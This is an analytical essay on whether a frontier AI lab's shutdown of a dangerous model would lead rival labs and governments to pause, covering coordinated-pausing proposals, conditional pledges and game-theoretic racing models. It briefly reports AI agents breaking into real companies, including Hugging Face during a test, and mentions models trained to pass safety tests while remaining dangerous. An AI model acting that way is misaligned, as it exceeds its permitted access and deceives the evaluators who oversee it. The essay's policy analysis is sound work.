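However, the companies' record up to 2025 may be a poor guide to their later behaviour. Their models were weaker then, and the companies may have been right when they said that a model was too incompetent to steal its own weights. The pauses of summer 2026 came after models had broken into real companies. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paused until its own models had been involved in incidents.

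Labs' reluctance to shut down their models is a good reason to expect few shutdowns, but it is weaker evidence about how rivals would respond to one. A lab that shuts down a model has overcome its reluctance, and the more companies hate turning off their products, the more convincing that should be to rivals. But the first lab to stop will probably be the most cautious one, and the labs still running have already shown that they are harder to convince or care more about winning. This is some reason to expect rivals to need more persuading than the first lab did, though it doesn't show that they can't be persuaded.

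### The race with China

Governments could make the remaining labs stop even if those labs weren't convinced they should. The main argument that governments wouldn't do this is that foreign competitors would carry on. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

Nobody has properly tested whether China would pause. The Chinese foreign ministry complained about fear-mongering two days after Amodei called for a global slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But he also urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that America would keep its lead (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China would have rejected those terms even if it wanted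 a joint pause. Castillo and Chan also reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Still, no Chinese official had offered to stop, and the foreign ministry was calling for AI development to be promoted. Bessent had good reason to doubt that China would pause alone, but much less evidence about what it would do if the United States offered to pause too.

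His argument also assumes that China would overtake the United States during a pause, but that depends on the pause's length. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent himself had estimated the American lead at three to six months in April 2026. If he was right, the United States could have stopped all frontier training for two weeks, as OpenAI did with its latest models, and stayed ahead. A six-week pause would probably not have lost the lead either, but an indefinite one would have, unless China also stopped.

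A shutdown at one company would set the country back less than a nationwide one, because the other American labs would still be working. Someone who accepts Bessent's argument could therefore let one lab close without much concern, but would have a strong reason to stop the closure from spreading and might even press the remaining labs to make up the lost ground. This prediction about governments is the most direct challenge to the hope that one shutdown would lead to others.

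Whether falling behind China would be the worst outcome is a matter of judgement. President Trump seemed to agree with Bessent, saying that week that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, but he also predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. The more someone expects AI to escape human control, the less reason they will see to build it before China does. The idea of a single race may also be misleading. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the host noted that the Trump administration often uses the race to justify limits on AI regulation, although the two countries have different strategies and goals.

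Bessent's argument includes a condition that would refute it, unlike the prediction that people will dismiss every warning. He said that America can't pause because China won't, so a Chinese pause that American officials could check would remove his stated reason. But a Chinese official could make the same argument about America. As long as each government expects the other to continue, both will continue, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

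Bessent soon became more open to talks with China. Eight days after his remark, he said that the United States was willing to discuss "avoiding shared risks", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, although the administration was still rejecting calls to slow down. The agreement that Trump and Xi made later that month included a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and by November Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the channel works, each government could learn quickly that a model from the other country had done something dangerous. Neither has said that it would stop anything after such an alert.

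## The case that it depends on what was agreed beforehand

On the third view, most rival labs will stop only if they, or their governments, have already said what they will do when another lab finds something dangerous. Otherwise, when a lab shuts down a dangerous model, its rivals' leaders have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether the danger applies to their own models, what to stop and for how long. Most will carry on, because each knows that a competitor may use the time to get ahead.

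Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which accepted that a single lab could pause immediately but argued that this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because another company would take the lead and the world would still lack a process for deciding together how fast to develop AI.

### From one lab's finding to a joint pause

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described an arrangement that would supply the missing promises. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

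1. Testers check a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it, delays any scheduled runs and does not release it. The developer treats similar models the same way, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
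3. The other developers learn of the failure from the first lab, from a public announcement or from a third party such as an auditor. They then pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first lab isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards. The others take matching measures where they need them.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the threshold for pausing, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

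If labs have already agreed to pause together when a model fails a test, rivals don't have to judge whether the first lab is sincere, incompetent or looking for publicity. A general moratorium, like the one an open letter called for in 2023, would stop everyone even if no one had found a danger.

The scheme does not define how dangerous a capability must be to cause a pause, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. Alaga and Schuett suggested comparing the models' design, size, training data and computing power, but left the measure to later research. If the scheme had been in force at the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have notified the other labs, and each would have had to pause any model similar to the two involved. A lab that wanted to keep working could have argued that its models were different. Unless the agreement defines similarity in advance, the labs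 will have that argument during the crisis, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

Deciding when to resume could cause a similar dispute. Alaga and Schuett expected the other developers to want to restart sooner than the lab that found the problem, since the failed model was not theirs. If each lab decides for itself when it is safe to resume, the joint pause may end as soon as the least worried one wants to restart.

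Of 51 experts surveyed at the time, 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the question did not specify whether a lab should also pause because of a competitor's finding, which is harder to ask of a lab. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, only "abstract plausibility considerations".

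### Who would enforce the pause

Alaga and Schuett compared four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes the labs comply.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The labs, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | A lab hides its results or ignores the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other labs, through penalties in a contract | A lab pays the penalty and carries on |
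| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | The auditor | Labs refuse to give one organisation so much power |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | Lawmakers act too late, or the regulator is too lenient |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because nobody has to negotiate a contract or pass a law, but it is also the weakest. Public attention fades, and the prospect of money or national advantage may outweigh embarrassment. A single lab that refuses to take part could cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett preferred every other version to it.

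A contract makes it expensive to break a promise, but courts in many countries usually make a company pay compensation rather than force it to do what it agreed. A lab with a very profitable new model might choose to pay, so Alaga and Schuett suggested tying the penalty to revenue. Labs could also make their promises to an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to pause when any member's model fails.

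Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would help and what labs might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests to every lab, tell the others if one failed, and decide when they could resume. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one candidate, ARC Evals, now called METR. But the auditor's judgement could cost labs billions of dollars, and they might take part only if their main competitors did too.

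In the longer term, they wanted a legal duty. It would probably produce the highest compliance, and it is the only version in which an elected government has a say in the decision to pause. But a law takes time to pass, and companies can lobby to weaken it. Lawmakers would also have to define "frontier AI model" and "dangerous capabilities" in words that stay accurate as the technology changes.

### "We stop if the others do"

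Even without a contract, a lab can tell its rivals what it will do by making a conditional pledge, which is a public promise to stop if others stop. Whether one lab's shutdown then leads others to stop depends on the exact condition.

Suppose there are three labs, A, B and C. B has promised to stop if any other lab does, and C has promised to stop if both of the others do. If A shuts down its model, B stops, and then C does too. But if B had made the same promise as C, neither would stop after A's shutdown, and both would have kept their word. Conditional pledges can therefore make every lab sound willing to stop even when one lab's shutdown would not lead any other to stop.

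Anthropic's pledge of June 2026 is closer to C's. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its leading competitors verifiably did the same and that systems existed for checking such a pause. It said that the world did not yet have these systems. The company stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. The pledge also refers to other developers in general, so a shutdown at OpenAI alone would probably not meet the condition.

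Anthropic's chief executive made a different kind of pledge in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This pledge depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, so a rival's shutdown would matter only if it changed them. In the same passage, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world, unless he meant only a pause without verification.

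OpenAI's leaders have been vaguer. Sam Altman told reporters in July that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios, and said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Neither remark commits OpenAI to anything if a competitor stops. OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

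Elon Musk's position is less clear. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible" and that Musk "would never slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In July Mowshowitz pointed out that Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was missing from the companies whose staff had signed Pacing the Frontier. Yet Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown that September, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A leader who supports a general slowdown commits to much less than one who names the event that would make their own company stop.

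### Triggers and speed limits

A plan can require labs to stop when one finds a danger, or it can slow them all down whether or not anyone has found one. Only the first kind would turn one lab's shutdown into a wider pause. Most 2026 proposals are of the second kind or don't specify whether one lab's discovery would require the others to stop.

In its June call, Anthropic wrote that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company did not specify these itself, and it did not respond when Scientific American asked how the pause would work. Its main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. A mechanism aimed at that might be triggered by the pace of the whole field rather than by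 one lab's discovery.

Six days later Amodei proposed something closer to a trigger, a law that would require tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and let the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A failed test would then have consequences for the lab that built the model, which covers the first two steps of coordinated pausing. Competitors would not have to stop too unless the law required it.

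The July letter, Pacing the Frontier, asked the US government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need. It did not ask for a pause or a trigger. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but would like to have the option (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That modest request helps explain why so many people signed. By one count, which Mowshowitz quoted, the signers included nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

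In September the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wanted the labs to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. They described that summer's incidents as a warning shot, but left it to the labs to decide what would make everyone slow down.

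Amodei's September essay proposed three measures. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the limits would only slow progress. But he also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. If labs did that after every serious incident, they would be carrying out the third step of coordinated pausing without a contract. However, Amodei was only asking them to do this, and nobody had agreed.

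The companies signed a much weaker agreement that month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The auditor reports to the company's own board. None of the four practices requires a company to tell its rivals about a dangerous finding, or to stop because of a rival's finding. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

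His November essay gave the most specific number, a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research inside the lab. The wait would slow the cycle of models helping to build their successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

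This is a speed limit too, because the wait begins when a lab finishes training a model, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. It could still help a warning spread, because testers would have two or three months to find a fault and tell other labs before the model had helped build its successor.

The delay may be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research slows only a little because the lab keeps using its previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,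 had compared that earlier plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

### Competition law, false alarms and secrecy

An agreement between labs to pause could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Rivals who jointly hold back products can keep prices high, and American courts may not accept that they did so for the public good. Alaga and Schuett suggested two ways to avoid this problem. Each lab could make its own commitment without discussing it with competitors, or an auditor could tell the other labs about a failed test without the labs talking to each other. Alaga and Schuett were not competition lawyers, and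 they recommended that labs get a legal opinion.

Antitrust law is still a concern. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems in his comment on signing the July letter, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. But governments can make exceptions to these laws, as they have for other industries. They can also order a pause themselves, in which case the labs would not need an agreement. Competition law therefore gives labs a good reason to involve a government early, but it does not rule out a joint pause.

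False alarms are harder to deal with. Under coordinated pausing, one mistaken test result would stop several companies at once, and after a few mistakes they might ignore a real danger. Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold so that pauses would be rare, but a higher threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model will pass. Testing can also be dangerous, since evaluators have to provoke the behaviour they are looking for. Alaga and Schuett compared some tests to gain-of-function research, and three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one such test.

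Labs might also keep their findings secret, because they already worry about bad publicity and, under a joint pause, reporting a failure would stop their own work. A lab could avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, or train its models to pass the tests while remaining dangerous. Alaga and Schuett also argued the opposite, that labs would invest more in safety and share what they learned to avoid being paused. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who does the testing. A lab that tests its own models can choose not to look, but an outside auditor with private tests and a right to notify everyone makes that much harder. The evaluators Amodei proposed would also help, since their duties include reporting incidents.

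Even if labs kept to a pause, it could lose much of its value when it ended. Labs that stopped large training runs but kept improving their methods on small models could combine those improvements afterwards and make a sudden leap. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted a pause to restrict capabilities research as well as the release of models. But outsiders would find it much harder to check what researchers were working on than what a company was selling.

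### Checking a pause in other countries

A lab that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to stop. Within one country, evaluators inside each company could check that it had stopped, and cloud providers could refuse to supply computing power during a pause. The United States and China have no equivalent arrangement with each other. In its June call, Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. A country that secretly continued could take the lead, so countries would be strongly tempted to cheat. The company cited the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify agreements on complex technologies, but noted that the verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

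Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people worried too much about China catching up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less interest in frontier models because they feared trouble with the Communist Party. The last reason now looks weak, since Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese models with published weights were closing the gap. The argument about short pauses still holds, because a pause of a few weeks would not erase the American lead.

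Lifland argued that a long pause would probably require an international deal, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He criticised Amodei's November essay for implying that a slowdown in the United States alone might be enough. Ball thought the deal could involve few parties, because a commitment by the United States and China would sway many other countries. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed for reporting serious AI incidents already provides part of the notice that coordinated pausing requires, but verification and a promise to pause are still missing.

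### The charge that leaders are protecting their position

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Anthropic's June call came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, which encouraged the suspicion that it wants rules to hold back its competitors. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call to slow down was genuine.

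Some details of the November plan don't fit the accusation. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and said that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted comfortable rules would be more likely to ask for a single weak national standard and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law used the same test, a lab that was catching up would not have to wait, so the rule would mostly burden the leaders. But 14 days is a short delay, and large companies can usually afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones.

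Alaga and Schuett warned that labs could abuse coordinated pausing. A leading lab might dishonestly report a danger to delay its competitors, and a lab that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. They thought that transparent tests and whistleblower protection would deter this, because several teams would have to cooperate in the lie. A mutual auditor would be a stronger safeguard, since no lab could then start or end a pause by itself.

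## Whether a rival gains by continuing

Without an agreement, a rival has to decide for itself whether another lab's shutdown is a reason to stop. Its leaders may care about the public good, but a harder test is whether stopping would also serve the company's own interest. The following example shows when it would, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose Lab A has shut down its model because of a dangerous defect, and Lab B is deciding whether to stop too. Stopping is worth 3 to B, in whatever units its leaders use to compare outcomes. Continuing is worth 4 if B's model is sound, because B can keep selling a better product, and −6 if the model shares A's defect. If B puts the chance of a shared defect at p, it can expect 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, from continuing. B stops only if p is above 10 per cent, because continuing is then worth less than 3.

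The −6 is correct only if B bears all of the harm. Much of the damage from a dangerous model would probably fall on other people, and a company might compensate them for only part of it. If B's own payoff is −1 when the defect is shared, it can expect 4 − 5p from continuing, and it stops only when p is above 20 per cent. B's leaders would then accept twice the risk they did before, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

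A's shutdown can also make continuing more attractive to B. If A was B's main competitor, many of A's customers will move to B. Suppose this raises B's payoff with a sound model from 4 to 5. Even if B bears all the harm, it now continues unless p is above about 18 per cent. The shutdown spreads only if it raises B's estimate of the danger enough to outweigh the extra business.

### What a rival learns from the shutdown

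Suppose B initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that its model has a defect like A's. When B gets new evidence, it should multiply those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if its model has the defect than if it doesn't.

For instance, A might publish a test for the defect, and B's model might fail it. If a defective model is five times as likely to fail as a sound one, the odds that B's model has the defect rise to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21 per cent. B should then stop, even if it would bear only part of the harm. But A might publish only a short statement that its model was too dangerous to keep. A could also have stopped because of poor engineering or a lack of money, so B may think the statement only twice as likely if its own model has the defect. The odds then rise only to 2 to 19, a probability of just under 10 per cent, and B continues.

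A gave up the same amount in both cases, but only the clear evidence changed B's decision. A large sacrifice helps convince B that A is sincere, but A can be sincere about a fault that B's model doesn't have. A lab that wants others to follow may therefore achieve more by publishing a test they can run than by making a larger sacrifice.

If B initially puts the probability of a shared defect at 5 per cent, the evidence must be slightly more than twice as likely with a shared defect as without one to bring B to the 10 per cent threshold. If B starts at 1 per cent, the evidence must be 11 times as likely. The labs most confident that they don't share the defect therefore need the clearest evidence, and they may also be the least willing to run the test.

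### Two games

The analysis so far assumes that A has already stopped. If A might restart, B also has to consider the case where A is building. Suppose each lab gets 1 if both continue, and a lab that stops alone gets 0, because it loses its customers and is still exposed to the other lab's mistakes. For simplicity, these two payoffs don't depend on B's estimate of the risk.

| What the labs do | B's payoff if it puts the chance of a shared defect at 5% | B's payoff if it puts the chance at 21% |
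|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| A stops, B continues | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| A continues, B stops | 0 | 0 |

At 5 per cent, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. B does better by continuing whether A stops (3.5 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). If the same is true for A, both labs continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to stop together and get 3 each.

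At 21 per cent, the labs are in an assurance game, in which each does best by doing what the other does. Neither gains by restarting once both have stopped, but neither gains by stopping first while both are building, so they can stay in a race that neither wants. To stop, B needs only good reason to believe that A has stopped and will not restart.

In July 2026 Axios described the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, but some of their leaders have talked more as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

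Hassabis's answer is the better evidence of an assurance game, because he said what he would do if the others stopped. Amodei's preference fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since labs in both would rather stop together than race. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he expected at least one company to be tempted to cheat. Both men were discussing a pause by every competitor, though, which is much more than one lab's shutdown.

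Labs can be in different games because they estimate the risk differently. A lab that puts the risk at 21 per cent would match a competitor's shutdown, while one that puts it at 5 per cent would continue and take the competitor's customers. Public statements from 2026 suggest this kind of division, as some leaders say they would stop if everyone else did and others have given no sign that they would. A lab can also move from one game to the other when its estimate of the risk changes.

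### Models of firms that can stop

Several economists and philosophers have recently built more detailed models. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology, and each decides when to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, so stopping is closer to a permanent shutdown than to a pause. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and only the more advanced firm's progress adds to that risk.

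In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rival has stopped compares the growth in its profits with the chance of disaster. If another year of development would permanently raise profits by 20 per cent, the firm continues as long as the risk of disaster in that year is below about 20 per cent. It accepts such a high risk because the model includes only the firm's lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Above a certain level of risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, as in an assurance game. Below that level, the remaining firm continues for a while after its rival stops.

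One firm's shutdown leads the other to stop only if the other finds out in time. Fudenberg and Koh found that when news of a shutdown travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. (In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.) A firm that stops in secret, or that others don't believe, falls behind and gains nothing. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop under any circumstances, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Faster news usually helps, but when the firms have moderate trust in each other's willingness to stop, it can also lead each to wait for the other to go first.

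Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then studied firms that can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. The firms' top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower, steady speed, g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. What the firms do depends on the risk of racing, which the two economists summarise in a single number, λ:

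- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research) are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing without limit is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls in the middle range. Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety research, and its rival catches up and keeps racing. The leader then has to race again and gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing throughout. But if the rival plans to slow down once it catches up, the leader's decision to slow starts a lasting joint slowdown. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

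Under the cooperative plan, the firm that is behind keeps racing after the leader slows down, and slows down itself only once it has caught up. Someone watching the early stages might therefore conclude too soon that the leader's restraint hadn't spread.

A joint slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work, because one can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner. But both of their models have only two firms, which know how the risk depends on their progress. Real labs disagree about the risk, and this is often the main obstacle to a joint slowdown.

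Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that choose once whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. They assumed a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a country that raced wins, and none if a country that paused wins. Their formulas can be applied to two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires. Each country would then match the other's pause if it thought catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It would pause while the other raced only if it thought catastrophe at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, a country would do best to pause if it saw its rival pause and believed the pause was real.

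Roussel and colleagues found that a country that is well ahead may choose to pause, and that the other may keep racing because the pause gives it its best chance to overtake. A shutdown by the leading lab may be the most convincing, but it would also give rivals the most to gain by continuing.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were more hopeful. They argued that no party is certain to race, and that opponents are substantially less likely to race against a party that holds back, partly because its restraint changes what they expect to gain or lose. As evidence that there was not yet a real race, they noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many leading models had published weights. They took no position on how to respond to an opponent who would certainly race regardless.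 Their evidence was from mid-2025, and by September 2026 Trump and Bessent were calling AI a contest that America had to win.

These arguments assume that people respond sensibly to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Paired volunteers chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. But Unsafe choices increased the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

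Players facing a maximum of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. Their opponents' choices affected them much more. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and to switch to Safe after their opponent had played Safe. This gives some support to the idea that visible restraint can spread. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players also could not leave the race, and an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

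### When one competitor drops out

A shutdown leaves fewer labs in the race, which may affect the others even if none of them stops. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model that can be used to estimate this effect. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so more care means slower progress. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

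Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and when μ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

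If μ and e are both 1, five teams run an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If one team shuts down, the other four continue, but each raises its level of safety from 0.2 to 0.25 because it has one fewer competitor to beat. The risk then falls to 75 per cent. Halving e, the level of enmity, would reduce the risk more, to 60 per cent with all five teams.

Having fewer teams doesn't always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make it safer when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and skill matters enough. In that case, only the less capable teams take risks, and one of those teams is less likely to win when there are more teams. A shutdown could then make the outcome slightly more dangerous.

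Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about everyone's capabilities tends to increase the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh generally found that transparency helps. The two results concern different information. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind reduces safety to stay ahead. In the 2026 models, each firm learns whether its rival has stopped or how far it has progressed, and can respond. A lab that hopes others will stop too should therefore make sure they can see that it has stopped, but it may do better not to reveal how close it was to a more powerful model.

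Economists had already studied a similar problem with pollution, where one country may cut its emissions and others may not follow. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) studied a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. After the cut, a little more pollution does less damage, so other countries have less reason to pay for cuts of their own and they pollute more. At best, their increase offsets part of the first country's cut, and at worst total emissions rise.

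This applies only partly to AI. If the danger comes from the most advanced model, as Fudenberg and Koh assumed, A's shutdown doesn't make B's next model safer. The closer parallel is that B may use the income from A's former customers to build faster. Hoel's framework was also static, as Zagonari noted in *International pollution problems* (1998), so it doesn't cover countries that watch each other and adjust over time. A country's cut can persuade others that pollution is more harmful than they had thought, and they may then cut their own emissions. A's shutdown would work the same way if it raised B's estimate of the chance of a shared defect from 5 to 21 per cent.

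### A chain of five labs

Conditional pledges can set off a chain of shutdowns, but a chain can also happen among labs that have promised nothing. For example, five labs might each stop once a certain number of others have stopped, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the lab with a threshold of 0 finds a defect and stops, the lab with a threshold of 1 stops too. Two labs have then stopped, which is enough for the lab with a threshold of 2, and so on until all five have stopped.

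If the second lab instead waits for two others to stop, the first lab still stops. No other lab follows, because each is waiting for at least two.

Four of the five labs are exactly as willing to stop as they were in the first case, but someone who saw only the results would probably think the first group was cautious and the second was reckless. For the same reason, when nobody follows a real shutdown, some may still have been close to following. In the second group, one more stop for any reason would be enough to make the rest stop. If a government ordered the most reluctant lab to close, the two labs with a threshold of 2 would stop, and then so would the last one.

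A real lab's decision to stop depends on more than how many others have stopped. It probably cares more about a close competitor than about several distant ones, and its threshold for stopping would change with the evidence. A lab can make its threshold public through a conditional pledge, but most haven't made one. Later shutdowns may also reveal less about the danger than the first. If the third lab stopped only because two others had, the fourth learns nothing new about its own model, though it has fewer competitors to worry about.

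### Rivals in the labs' safety policies

The labs' safety policies contain some evidence about how they would respond to each other. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would even consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

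This clause lets OpenAI lower its standards in response to a careless rival, but a rival's shutdown would not trigger it. The condition about overall risk may also be fairly easy to meet, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a company can argue that a second adds little risk.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the company's policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

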